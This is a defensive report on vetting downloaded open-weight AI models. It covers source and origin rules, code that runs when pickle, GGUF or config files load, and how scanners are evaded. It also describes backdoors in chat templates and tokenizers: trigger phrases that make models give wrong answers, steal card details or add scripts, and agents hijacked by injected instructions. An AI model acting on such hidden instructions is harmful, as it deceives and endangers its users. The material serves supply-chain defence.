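Suppose a support team wants to use OpenAI's Privacy Filter to remove personal details from customer emails. This counts as critical use because the model will process customer data. The reviewer follows the link from OpenAI's own announcement to `openai/privacy-filter`, records the commit and hashes, and checks the licence and format. An official source only qualifies the model for consideration, so the team also runs it on, say, 200 invented emails and counts how many of the names and account numbers it misses. If the results and documentation are good enough, the reviewer and the person responsible for the customer data approve that version for six months.

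A second team asks for a smaller, quantised copy so that the filter can run on ordinary laptops, but the policy doesn't allow this copy. It comes from a volunteer whom nobody at the company knows. Quantising changes the file, so its hash can't match any hash from OpenAI, and the reviewer can't check the copy against the original.

The team can instead quantise the approved weights itself and record the tool's version, the settings, and the hashes before and after. If the volunteer published the same details, the team might produce an identical file, which would show that the volunteer's copy was faithful, although the team would no longer need it.

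The third request is for a version of the filter that an unknown account has fine-tuned for medical records and describes as more accurate than the original. The company can't remake this one from OpenAI's weights without the training data and settings. It can run a trial with invented patient records to test the claim about accuracy. The trial wouldn't show whether some rare phrase changes the model's behavior, which is much harder to test.

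If the trial goes well, the company can ask the author for the data and the training recipe, check the data, and fine-tune the approved model itself. If the author refuses, the company could collect its own examples. Making an exception would be a mistake, because the missing evidence is about how the model was trained, and better accuracy on patient records doesn't provide that evidence.

### The developer's country as a criterion

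So far the policy has no rule about where a developer is based. Governments disagree about whether it should include one, and the GSA clause shows how hard such a rule is to write.

The first draft of the clause, from March 2026, required American AI systems and prohibited foreign AI altogether. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) defined American AI systems as those developed and produced in the United States. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) point out in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the ban covered every component of a system, including open-source components of foreign origin. Read literally, it could have disqualified an American model because of one library written by a programmer in Canada.

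In June, after heavy criticism from industry, GSA replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize the use of" models under US jurisdiction and control. The final clause keeps that approach. According to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, it requires contractors to maximise their use of systems developed, managed and operated in the United States, and to disclose whether a model was modified at a foreign government's request or to comply with its requirements.

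Under a partial exception in the final clause, contractors needn't pass the foreign-control requirements down to "fully open" models, whose makers publish the architecture, weights, code and data. FedScoop notes that open-weight models don't get this exception. The exception therefore doesn't cover most of the well-known Chinese releases, including GLM-5.2.

Nvidia's external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, had argued during the consultation that obligations should depend on who handles the data, regardless of who wrote the model. GSA accepted part of this, and the duties now pass only to subcontractors that handle government data. A lab in Beijing whose weights run on an American contractor's server never receives that data, so the duties don't pass to it. The contractor would still need a good reason to choose the lab's model, because it must maximise its use of American systems.

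US defence law is stricter. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 directs the Department of Defense to block AI made by DeepSeek or its backer, the hedge fund High-Flyer, from the department's systems, and restricts contractors' use of it in defence work. The restriction appears to cover the models themselves, so running the weights offline wouldn't avoid it.

Several governments took narrower steps in early 2025. Australia ordered its agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services from government devices, and Taiwan told its agencies not to use DeepSeek. Italy's data protection authority blocked the company from processing Italian users' data. They were responding largely to a chatbot that sends conversations to servers in China. An organisation that runs downloaded weights on its own machines doesn't send its conversations to those servers, so it shouldn't treat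 such a ban as evidence against the weights.

#### The case for exclusion

The House Homeland Security Committee compares Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. The committee thinks models could be harder to remove, because people adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin. It also argues that a model reflects its developers' priorities, and that Chinese developers increasingly answer to the Chinese government.

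The argument about government influence is the most relevant to a source policy. A government that can pressure a developer could have it train a model to behave differently in certain situations. A buyer can't rule this out by reading the weights, and the committee warns that ordinary evaluations may not detect it.

Some evidence suggests that the political content of a prompt can change a model's behaviour in ways that tests on ordinary programming tasks would miss. The security company CrowdStrike reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious flaws in about 19% of cases under ordinary conditions, and in about 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this might be an accidental effect of training on politically acceptable answers, and didn't claim to have found a deliberate backdoor.

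Some of the committee's other arguments don't support exclusion by individual companies. The committee describes attacks on South Korean banks in which the intruder reportedly used a Chinese testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Attackers can download that model whether or not the banks approve it. The committee also warns that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models. That would be a good reason not to depend on future releases, but weights a company has already downloaded will keep working.

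#### The case against exclusion

A model's country of origin doesn't show whether someone has tampered with it. A rule against Chinese developers would have let through the fake Privacy Filter, which carried OpenAI's name. A policy that focuses on nationality and doesn't check accounts or hashes would miss the kind of attack that companies have encountered on model hubs.

Open weights also let an organisation run a model without internet access, so it can't send data to a hostile developer. The model can still give bad advice or write insecure code, so isolation helps much more with a summarising tool than with a programming agent. Anyone can inspect an open model's configuration and chat template, but the weights are much harder to inspect.

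Exclusion also has a drawback, since it would have ruled out GLM-5.2 for Hugging Face's investigation. The House Homeland Security Committee itself finds that no American open-weight model can compete with the Chinese ones on the combination of price and performance that buyers want. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini in five of seven comparisons by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

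#### What the tests of Chinese models found

CAISI, part of the US standards institute NIST, has tested several Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The most useful finding for deployers is that agents running on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as those on leading American models to follow malicious instructions they encountered in simulated tasks. CAISI also found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was heavily censored in Chinese, at rates NIST describes as similar to those of R1-0528.

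In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on cybersecurity, software, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* puts it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI estimated each model's overall ability from which tasks it solved and how hard each task was. *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026), on the Russian news site takoekino.pro, gives the resulting scores as about 800 for DeepSeek, 999 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5.

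Critics cited there object that two of the nine benchmarks are private, so outsiders can't reproduce the result, and that the gap was widest on those two. On one of them, a set of cybersecurity puzzles, GPT-5.5 scored 71% and DeepSeek about 32%. On a public test of graduate-level science, DeepSeek scored 90%, one point behind Opus 4.6. Private questions have the advantage that a developer can't train a model on them, so the criticism doesn't show that the private results are wrong.

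CAISI also claimed that the gap between the two countries was widening. The independent Artificial Analysis index, which combines results from many benchmarks, showed the gap staying roughly constant. The Decoder suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The next test is harder to dismiss as political because a British institute was involved.

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. They gave Moonshot's newer model 41 known vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript and measured how far it got towards a working attack. In a second test, the model had to break into a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The figures below come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide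 margin*.

| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on the browser vulnerabilities | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Vulnerabilities that gave full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders. Its safeguards didn't block it from helping with either task. The institutes had switched off the American models' external safeguards to measure their full ability, so the table doesn't compare how well the models refuse.

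The lead shown in the table may already be out of date. The House Homeland Security Committee cites an American developer's September report that the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind GLM, could build complete attacks at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The developer competes with Zhipu and so has an interest in such a finding, but the committee says NIST also identified the model as the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far.

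These tests measure ability, obedience to bad instructions and censorship. They don't show whether any Chinese lab has planted a backdoor. A company choosing a model for support emails has little reason to care whether the model can attack a browser. If the model will act as an agent, hijacking matters a great deal, but the company can test for that itself, on the exact version it plans to use and on the American alternatives.

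#### A workable rule on origin

On this evidence, a complete ban on Chinese models seems hard to justify for most organisations. The sample policy could instead add a row on model origin. The organisation follows any law or contract that restricts a developer. For trials and internal use, origin makes no difference as long as the model runs on the organisation's own machines without internet access. For critical use, and for any model that writes code for important systems, the reviewer should prefer a comparable model from a developer outside the reach of a hostile government. If none exists, the reviewer can require more testing, including prompts on politically sensitive subjects, and human review of the code.

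A rule on origin has to apply to the base model as well as to the model named on the download page. According to The Decoder, the maker of Cursor, an American programming tool, built its own coding model on a Chinese open-weight model. A company with such a rule would need to ask Cursor's maker what the model was built from and put the answer in the approval record.

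## Finding code that runs when a model is loaded

The sample policy accepts safetensors files, sets a condition for GGUF, and requires an exception for pickle files and custom Python code. It treats the formats differently because opening a safetensors file copies numbers into memory, while opening a pickle file runs a small program that came with the model. An attacker who writes that program can steal passwords before the model answers any questions.

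### Why opening a pickle file can run code

A trained model in Python's memory is a collection of nested objects, such as dictionaries, arrays and layers. Pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, turns them into a list of instructions for rebuilding them. When someone loads the file, a small virtual machine inside Python follows the instructions in order. It keeps unfinished pieces on a stack, where the last item added is the first removed.

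To restore one array of weights, the instructions do roughly this:

1. Import a function that rebuilds arrays, which the file identifies by name.
2. Put the array's dimensions and the location of its numbers on the stack.
3. Call the function with those values and put the resulting array on the stack.
4. Attach the array to the model.

The import and the call are the dangerous steps. The import can name almost any function on the machine, and the call passes it whatever values the file contains, so an attacker can name a function that runs operating-system commands instead of one that rebuilds arrays. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li et al., 2025) notes that this danger has been publicised since 2011. Libraries still use pickle because the same freedom lets them save any kind of model without designing a file format for it.

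A file's extension doesn't reliably show whether it contains a pickle. PyTorch's .pt files are usually ZIP archives with a pickle inside. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found that loading .npy, .joblib, .keras and .nemo files can also load a pickle.

Kellas and colleagues found pickle models in about 45% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. New releases seem to have mostly moved to safer formats, while many people still use older models. Part of the gap may come from the method, though, since the first count relied on file extensions.

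A repository with a safetensors file can still contain a pickle. Publishers often keep the pickled weights after converting a model, and some people who fine-tune a model upload their training settings as a pickle. Setting `use_safetensors=True` stops Transformers from loading pickled weights when it finds no safetensors version.

### What a safetensors file contains

A safetensors file has three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is text in JSON, a common format for structured data, and lists the name, number type, shape and position of every tensor (an array of numbers). The rest of the file contains the tensors' numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling code.

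Take a file with one tensor called "w", which has 2 rows and 3 columns of 16-bit numbers. Each number takes 2 bytes, so the tensor takes 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 bytes. Its header is:

```json
{"w":{"dtype":"F16","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,12]}}
```

This text is 57 bytes long, and the usual software pads it with seven spaces to reach a multiple of eight. The first eight bytes of the file therefore contain the number 64. The offsets count from the end of the header, so the tensor starts at byte 8 + 64 = 72 of the file and ends at byte 84, the end of the file.

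A loader can't trust any of these numbers, because whoever made the file chose them. It has to make several checks before it reads the tensor:

- The file has at least eight bytes, and the header fits inside it. The loader should also set a maximum header size, which is 100 MB in the official library.
- The header is valid JSON, with no repeated tensor names and only number types that the loader knows.
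- The shape matches the offsets. Here 2 × 3 × 2 must equal 12 − 0.
- The first tensor starts at offset 0, each later one starts where the previous one ended, and the last one ends at the end of the file.

Suppose the header gave the shape as 2 by 300 but left the offsets unchanged. A loader that didn't check the shape against the offsets would expect 1,200 bytes and read 1,188 bytes past the end of the file's data. The loader should also check for overflow when it multiplies the dimensions, since very large ones can overflow 64-bit arithmetic and produce a small, plausible result. The last check also rejects any program attached after the weights.

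Independent auditors have examined safetensors, and Kellas and colleagues report that people consider it secure. That judgement covers only how the file loads. A model with a planted backdoor can still pass every check for code that runs during loading.

### GGUF and the data after the last tensor

A GGUF file begins with the letters "GGUF", a version number, the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The metadata follows, including the network's dimensions, the tokenizer's vocabulary and the chat template. A list of the tensors is next, with the name, dimensions, data type and offset of each. After some padding, the rest of the file should be weights.

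GGUF has no instructions for calling functions either, but the engine later runs its chat template. The engine should run the template in a restricted environment that can't reach the rest of the machine, as current versions of Transformers do. This wouldn't stop a template that only alters the model's answers.

The format doesn't prevent anyone from adding data after the last tensor, and the Mir2k account hid its trojan there. A program can check for such data by reading the tensor list, working out where each tensor ends, and comparing the last of these positions with the file's length.

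Suppose a model file's weights start at byte 1,000,000 and its only tensor is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix stored in Q4_0, a four-bit format that packs 32 weights into an 18-byte block. The 16,777,216 weights fill 524,288 blocks, or 9,437,184 bytes, so the file should end at byte 10,437,184. If the file is 12,000,000 bytes long, the model doesn't use the last 1,562,816 bytes. A few bytes of padding at the end are normal, but more than a megabyte is a good reason to reject the file.

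Compressing the hidden program doesn't evade this check, which uses only lengths. An attacker could instead put the program in a metadata entry, in a gap between tensors or in an extra tensor that the network never uses. A careful checker therefore also rejects gaps and compares the list of tensors with the list for the original model.

### Code outside the weights

If a model comes with custom Python code, Transformers runs it when the user loads the model with `trust_remote_code=True`. The code has the same access to files and passwords as that user, whatever format the weights are in.

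Someone should read such code before it runs, and the organisation should keep its own copy. Pinning the model's commit may not be enough, because the configuration file can refer to code in a different repository. Transformers has a separate setting, `code_revision`, to pin that code.

Underhill (2026), in *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution*, reported on 5 June that a flaw in Transformers had allowed models to run their own code even with `trust_remote_code` off, a setting that users had good reason to expect would prevent this. The code ran without the user being asked for consent, whereas the earlier Transformers flaw that CERT/CC described wrote a custom file to disk before the user was asked.

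Pluto Security, which found the flaw, explains its cause in *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*. Transformers copied every entry in a model's `config.json` into an internal object, including entries for private settings. One of these settings chooses the code for attention, the part of a network that relates pieces of text to one another. If it held the name of a Hugging Face repository, Transformers downloaded Python code from there and ran it. Loading a model with harmless safetensors weights could therefore run a stranger's code because of one line in its configuration.

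Pluto Security lists versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x as affected, and only on machines that also had the optional package `kernels`. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists every version before 5.3.0. Pluto Security's range is probably more accurate because Pluto Security identifies the change that introduced the flaw. Updating to 5.3.0 or later avoids the affected versions in both ranges.

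Users downloaded the affected versions about 232 million times in the six months before the fix, but this figure overstates the danger because `kernels` was downloaded only about 1.7 million times in that period, and a victim also had to load a malicious model. Pluto Security doesn't describe any real attack that used the flaw, but it rightly criticizes how the flaw was announced. Hugging Face released the fix on 4 March 2026, ten days after the report, but the public vulnerability entry didn't appear until 24 May. Until then, the only notice to users was one line in the release notes about a "kernels security issue".

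The fix blocks two private settings by name and requires `trust_remote_code` for attention code from outside Hugging Face's own collection. Pluto Security would prefer a list of permitted settings, because a list of forbidden ones works only if the developers think of every dangerous setting. Operators can search their stored configuration files for `_attn_implementation_internal`, which has no legitimate use in a downloaded model.

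Two other "safe" modes had failed in early 2025. A flaw in PyTorch let a crafted file run code even in the mode that should load only weights. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in the safe mode of Keras, another machine-learning library. These modes are still worth using, but after three failures it makes sense to load every new model as if it could run code.

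### What scanners miss

Most pickle scanners read a file's instructions without executing them. They collect the names of the functions the file would import and compare them with a denylist of dangerous functions, an allowlist of safe ones, or both. Hugging Face's scanner uses both and shows users any import on neither list.

The two models that got past this scanner with unusual compression and broken pickles became public in February 2025. The security company ReversingLabs found them and called the technique nullifAI. According to heise online's *Hugging Face*, the attacker compressed the files with 7z instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP. Each contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to the attacker's computer and waits for commands. PyTorch's ordinary loading function can't open 7z files, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs thought the model it examined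 looked like a test.

The broken pickles could still run code because Python's virtual machine carries out each instruction as it reaches it. If a scanner stops with an error on such a file, the error doesn't show whether the file is safe.

Liu and colleagues searched systematically for ways past four scanners, two of them services that Hugging Face uses. They found three kinds:

- **Unfamiliar packaging.** They found 22 routes by which five machine-learning frameworks reach a pickle, often through layers of archives and compression. All four scanners missed 19 of the routes entirely, even though the pickle inside contained an obvious attack.
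- **Errors in the scanner.** Some malformed files make a scanner stop while the framework goes on loading them. Of nine such errors, seven worked against all four scanners.
- **Unlisted functions.** Ordinary Python libraries contain functions that do something dangerous if they get the right input. Liu and colleagues found 133 that an attacker could use, and 89% of them got past the best scanner. The other three missed nearly all of them.

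DeepSeek-V3, a language model, wrote attacks using unlisted functions that an automatic search had picked out. Of the 108 attacks that passed an automatic test, 104 were valid. This suggests that scanner developers can't get far ahead of attackers by adding a few names to a denylist at a time.

In response, Protect AI updated its online scanner and Keras closed one of the routes. The developers of TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models, called one route an intended feature. Nvidia fixed one of two routes in its NeMo framework and postponed fixing the other for a year because a fix would have made the software unusable.

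Liu and colleagues were looking for functions that scanners don't know, so their 89% figure doesn't measure how much real malware gets through. Kellas and colleagues tested 84 files that earlier researchers had collected, mostly from Hugging Face. ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, caught 75 of them. Scanners work reasonably well against attackers who reuse old methods, but poorly when attackers test a file against scanners before uploading it.

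False alarms are also a problem. In popular new repositories, Qin and colleagues found 21 model files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe". They inspected all 21 by hand and judged them harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models that use a general-purpose Python function attackers also use. People may learn to ignore warnings if they often see them on harmless models.

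### Loaders that allow only certain functions

A restricted loader opens the pickle but refuses any function that isn't on its allowlist, so finding a dangerous function that nobody has heard of doesn't help an attacker. PyTorch's weights-only loader, which is now on by default, permits a small set of functions for rebuilding tensors and a few basic Python objects.

The allowlist leaves out functions that many legitimate models need. Kellas and colleagues were able to examine 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the weights-only loader forbids. People downloaded from these repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Some libraries avoid the problem by switching the loader off, possibly without their users' knowledge.

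PickleBall, the tool that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate allowlist for each library. Before a user loads a model for flair, a library that analyses text, PickleBall reads flair's source code. It starts from the type of model the user expects and works out which other types of object that model can contain, and which functions rebuild them. This produces a list of 1,186 permitted imports and a list of 62 permitted calls.

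PickleBall enforces the lists during loading with a replacement for Python's pickle module. If the file imports something unlisted, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and stops the program only if something tries to use the placeholder. This allows more harmless models to load, because many contain leftovers from training that they don't need for answering.

Kellas and colleagues compared PickleBall with three other tools on 252 models they considered harmless and 84 they considered malicious. One of the three, ModelTracer, runs the model file and monitors what it does.

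| Tool | How it works | Malicious models missed, out of 84 | Harmless models blocked or flagged, out of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist of function names | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Watches the file while it loads | 40 | 0 |
| Weights-only loader | One allowlist for all models | 0 | 95 |
| PickleBall | An allowlist for each library | 0 | 51 |

PickleBall loaded 17 of 18 flair models, while the weights-only loader loaded none. PickleBall loaded only 15 of 51 models in the newest YOLO group. It took 14 seconds to make an allowlist for a typical library and slowed loading by less than 2%.

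These results are good, but PickleBall isn't ready to use on every library. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of 5 of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them. An attacker might also find a harmful way to combine permitted functions, although Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack. Qin and colleagues later examined the 84 models labelled malicious in the test set and found that one was harmless.

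An allowlist also works only if each permitted name still refers to the original function. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) tests attacks that break this link. In the strongest one, the victim installs a Python package that replaces a permitted component with an altered one, and the model's pickle then refers to that component by its usual name. The weights-only loader stopped 39 of 1,000 such models, and none of the scanners on Hugging Face flagged the example that Pradhan and colleagues uploaded.

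They call this the first known attack to get past the weights-only loader, but that overlooks the PyTorch flaw of 2025. The attack also requires the victim to install a malicious package, and someone who can persuade a user to do that can usually run code on the machine already, without any model. Model pages sometimes list packages to install, but an organisation should load models only with packages it has chosen and pinned itself.

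Pradhan and colleagues also tested two attacks that work only if the victim turns off the weights-only loader. When left on, the loader stopped all 2,000 models that used these attacks. PickleScan, an open-source version of Hugging Face's scanner, detected none of the 3,000 malicious models across the three attacks. Fickling, a scanner with a very short allowlist, detected all of them but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models.

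### Tools that follow what a file does

DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, is designed to correct two of these weaknesses. It unpacks the file with the framework's own loading code, so it reaches the same pickle that the framework would, however many archives surround it. It then steps through the pickle's instructions itself. When it reaches a risky import or call, it records what would have happened and puts a symbol on the stack in place of the result, without executing the import or call.

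This record shows which functions the file names and how it uses them. DITTO discards the routine steps, which shortens the record by almost 90% on average, and uses a language model to assess whether the remaining behaviour is malicious. DITTO can therefore accept a YOLO model that uses the general-purpose function to look up part of its own network, but flag a file that uses the same function in an attack.

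Qin and colleagues tested DITTO on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, including seven that used Liu and colleagues' unfamiliar packaging. It caught every malicious model and wrongly flagged about seven harmless ones per run (0.7%). PickleScan also caught every malicious model it could scan, but it flagged 28.7% of the harmless ones.

The result depends heavily on the language model. When Qin and colleagues replaced the default, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mostly demonstrations that ran a harmless command. An attacker could also write text into the pickle to mislead the language model. DITTO withstood one such attempt, but one test is too few to rely on. Its detection claims also assume that nobody has tampered with the machine's software, so they don't cover the altered package in ShadowPickle.

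A sandbox instead lets the file run in an isolated environment. Software in the sandbox can watch system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. ModelTracer does this, but it reacts to only a few kinds of call and ignores suspicious reading and writing of files. That accounts for many of the 40 malicious models it missed.

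RE-MOAT, a tool by Digregorio and colleagues, divides a model's use into loading, answering and training, and defines which requests are normal in each phase. A model that has finished loading, for example, has little reason to start another program. They tested the tool on 77,974 models from Hugging Face and on demonstrations of known attacks, and report no missed attacks and almost no false alarms. Because it monitors what a model does, it also works on formats other than pickle and can catch code that doesn't run until the model is asked its first question. It can't detect an attack that doesn't happen during the test, for instance because the code recognises the sandbox or waits for a certain date.

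### A procedure for loading a new model

Since each of these methods fails in a different way, it makes sense to use several, starting with the cheapest.

**1. A data-only format is preferable.** A deployer can download the safetensors files, configuration and tokenizer at the pinned commit, and leave out any pickle files. If the model comes only as GGUF, the deployer should check for data after the last tensor. `trust_remote_code` should stay off unless someone has read the code. This step removes the easiest way to run code, but it misses dangerous configuration entries, flaws in the loading software and memory flaws in inference engines. It also can't show what the weights will do.

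**2. The scan should cover the whole folder.** The team should run a pickle scanner on every file, whatever its extension, and list all Python files and every reference in the configuration to another repository. An error, a timeout or an unsupported format should count as a failed scan, so that a file like those in the nullifAI case goes to a person for review instead of passing. Scanners miss dangerous functions that aren't on their lists and scripts that download their malware later, so a clean result only qualifies the model for the next step.

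**3. Converting pickle files in isolation.** If the only copy is a pickle, the operator should open it with the current weights-only loader in a disposable virtual machine that has no network connection, no passwords and only pinned packages. The operator should then save the tensors as safetensors, copy out only that file, check its header from outside the machine, and delete the machine. If the loader blocks a function, the operator can look it up and permit it for this conversion only.

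A virtual machine is better than a container here because containers share the host's operating-system kernel, and a flaw in the kernel could let code escape the container. Using a new machine for each model keeps one malicious file from altering the next model's weights. The record should include the hashes of the original and converted files.

Conversion removes the pickle's instructions but keeps the numbers, along with any backdoor in them. Conversion can fail for models that store more than tensors, and those models need their original library to rebuild the rest.

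**4. Loading the model without network access or credentials.** The converted model should run on a machine that can't reach the internet, under an account that can read the model's folder and little else. The account's environment variables shouldn't contain cloud keys or database passwords, since the malware from the AI agent looked for them there. An attack using the Transformers flaw would have failed at this step because it had to download its malicious code from Hugging Face. Some attacks start only when the model answers, so the test should also include asking it some questions and watching for new programs or attempts to connect.

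The same restrictions should stay in place in production as far as possible, but a server that answers users needs some connection to them, and malicious code could use the answers to send data out. Code that waits until after the test could also damage anything the account can write to. This step protects much less if the model later becomes an agent, because the model then has legitimate access to what an attacker would want.

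## Finding hidden behaviour in templates and weights

A model can pass every check for hostile code and still do harm, because people and programs act on the text it produces. Somebody may click on a web address in a support assistant's answer, and a programming agent may run a command that its model writes. An attacker can influence this text through the chat template, the tokenizer or the weights. A reviewer can read a template or a tokenizer and compare it with the developer's original, but nobody can read weights in this way.

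### Instructions hidden in a chat template

The inference engine runs the chat template on every request, before the model processes the input. Most templates are programs in Jinja2, a small language with conditions and loops. A template can therefore check whether the user's message contains a certain phrase and, if it does, add an instruction that the user never sees. The instruction goes where the operator's standing instructions normally go, so the model gives it high priority.

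Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*. They submitted an early version to a workshop at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They added fewer than ten lines to the templates in GGUF copies of 18 models, without changing the weights. The models came from seven families and had 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Each model answered 500 factual questions under each of four conditions: with the original or the altered template, and with or without the trigger phrase.

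The trigger was "please answer precisely", which a real user might easily write. When it appeared, the altered template added an instruction to give plausible but wrong answers, and average accuracy fell from 90% to 15%. The wrong answers were fluent, and one model's output named Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*. Without the phrase, the model's output was identical to its output with the original template.

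| Model | Accuracy with the original template | Accuracy with the altered template and trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 90.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.0% | 67.6% |
| Average of all 18 | 89.6% | 14.8% |

Within the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma families, the larger models obeyed the hidden instruction more often, so choosing a more capable model doesn't protect against it. Fogel and colleagues link this to the larger models' better instruction-following, although the study doesn't establish the cause.

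In another test, the phrase "include references if relevant" made the models add the attacker's web address to their answers. This worked about 90% of the time when the address was visible, 81% when it was in a hidden comment, and 67% when the model had to encode it. None of the models produced the address without the trigger phrase. Fogel's earlier paper, *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (2026), gave a success rate of over 90%, which is too high for the hidden and encoded versions in the later paper.

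Fogel and colleagues repeated the tests on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Success rates on the last three differed from those on llama.cpp by less than 5% on average. They compared the engines on only three of the 18 models, but the result is still believable because all four engines run the template before the model starts.

The attack is more serious when the model controls an agent. In one demonstration, an agent bought two items from a mock online shop. When the card form appeared, the template instructed the model to send the card details to the researchers' server. The model did so in all four trials, and each purchase went through normally. In five trials with a programming agent, the phrase "make it production ready" caused it to add the attacker's script to a web page without mentioning it.

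These demonstrations are small, but Fogel and colleagues also ran 2,268 episodes of AgentDojo, a standard test of whether outsiders can hijack an agent. The hidden instruction succeeded in 69% of triggered cases with GPT-OSS-20B, 61% with Mistral-8B and 19% with Qwen3-8B. A defence that marks text from emails and web pages as untrusted made no measurable difference, because the instruction came from the template.

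The researchers uploaded several poisoned models to Hugging Face, and the site's scanners flagged none of them. The scanners look for malware and unsafe pickles, but these templates contained only ordinary conditions and text. In June 2025 the researchers reported the problem to Hugging Face, which decided that it wasn't a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio replied that users were responsible for the models they download. Both answers look worse since the GGUF campaign of November 2026, which used this method. Pillar Security, where Fogel works, sells protection against such templates, but the researchers published their code and results so others can check them.

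### Comparing a template with the original

Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* describes how Splunk, a data-analysis company, looked for malicious templates in January 2026. Its scanner downloaded only the first 20 MB or so of each GGUF file, which is enough to read the template. Splunk collected metadata from about 156,000 files, reduced it to roughly 50 unique templates and found nothing malicious. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates on Hugging Face in April, so it is unclear how much of the total the 50 cover. The survey also came ten months before the November campaign.

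To check the chat template in a GGUF file, a reviewer compares it with the template in the developer's own repository at a pinned commit. The file's copy is in a metadata field called `tokenizer.chat_template`, and some files have more templates in fields whose names begin the same way. If the hashes of the two templates match, no further comparison is needed. Otherwise, a program can list the differences line by line, and someone has to read them. Fogel and colleagues have published a tool that compares the hashes and lists the differences.

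The main warning sign in a template is a condition that tests the user's words, followed by a new instruction to the model. Web addresses and demands for secrecy are also suspicious. An attacker can disguise the trigger by encoding or splitting it, but the disguise is still visible as an unexplained addition, since a template hardly ever needs to decode hidden text.

Many differences between templates are harmless. People who convert models often adapt the template to another engine, and Hodgkinson could generally explain the mismatches this way. Fogel and colleagues fear that comparing templates would raise too many false alarms to be practical at scale. That is a good objection for a hub with millions of files, but an organisation that approves 20 models a year can read 20 lists of differences.

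An operator can avoid most of this work by starting llama.cpp's server with the developer's template in a separate file, so the copy inside the GGUF file never runs. This doesn't help if the developer's own template is malicious.

Other small files can also change a model's answers. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, altered the output of 15 models with a wrapper script and a configuration file that worked only in combination. Someone who inspected either file alone could miss the attack. This threat is less likely, since the victim has to run the attacker's wrapper and have the attacker's secret key on their machine, but it is still a reason to approve the hashes of the whole folder together.

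### Altered tokenizers

A model outputs a series of numbers, and the tokenizer looks up the piece of text for each one. In Microsoft's Phi-4, number 1684 stands for "://", which appears in almost every web address. In *Tokenizer Tampering*, research for HiddenLayer, Divyanshu (2026) changed the text for 1684 so that every address led through an attacker's server. The model's weights and the numbers it produced did not change.

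Divyanshu also changed the entry for `ls`, a command that lists files, into a command that deletes a file. The most serious example altered the entry for the bracket that ends a request to use a tool. Each time the model wrote the bracket, the tokenizer added a second request that sent the machine's passwords and keys to the attacker.

The same technique can alter a model's input. NVIDIA describes a tokenizer with its vocabulary changed so that "deny" in the input reaches the model as "allow". Such a change could be disastrous in a system that approves payments or access.

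The attack works with both safetensors and GGUF files, and it survives fine-tuning because fine-tuning normally doesn't change the vocabulary. Divyanshu adds that people don't usually verify the vocabulary, and that security checks tend to look for malicious code, leaked secrets or altered weights.

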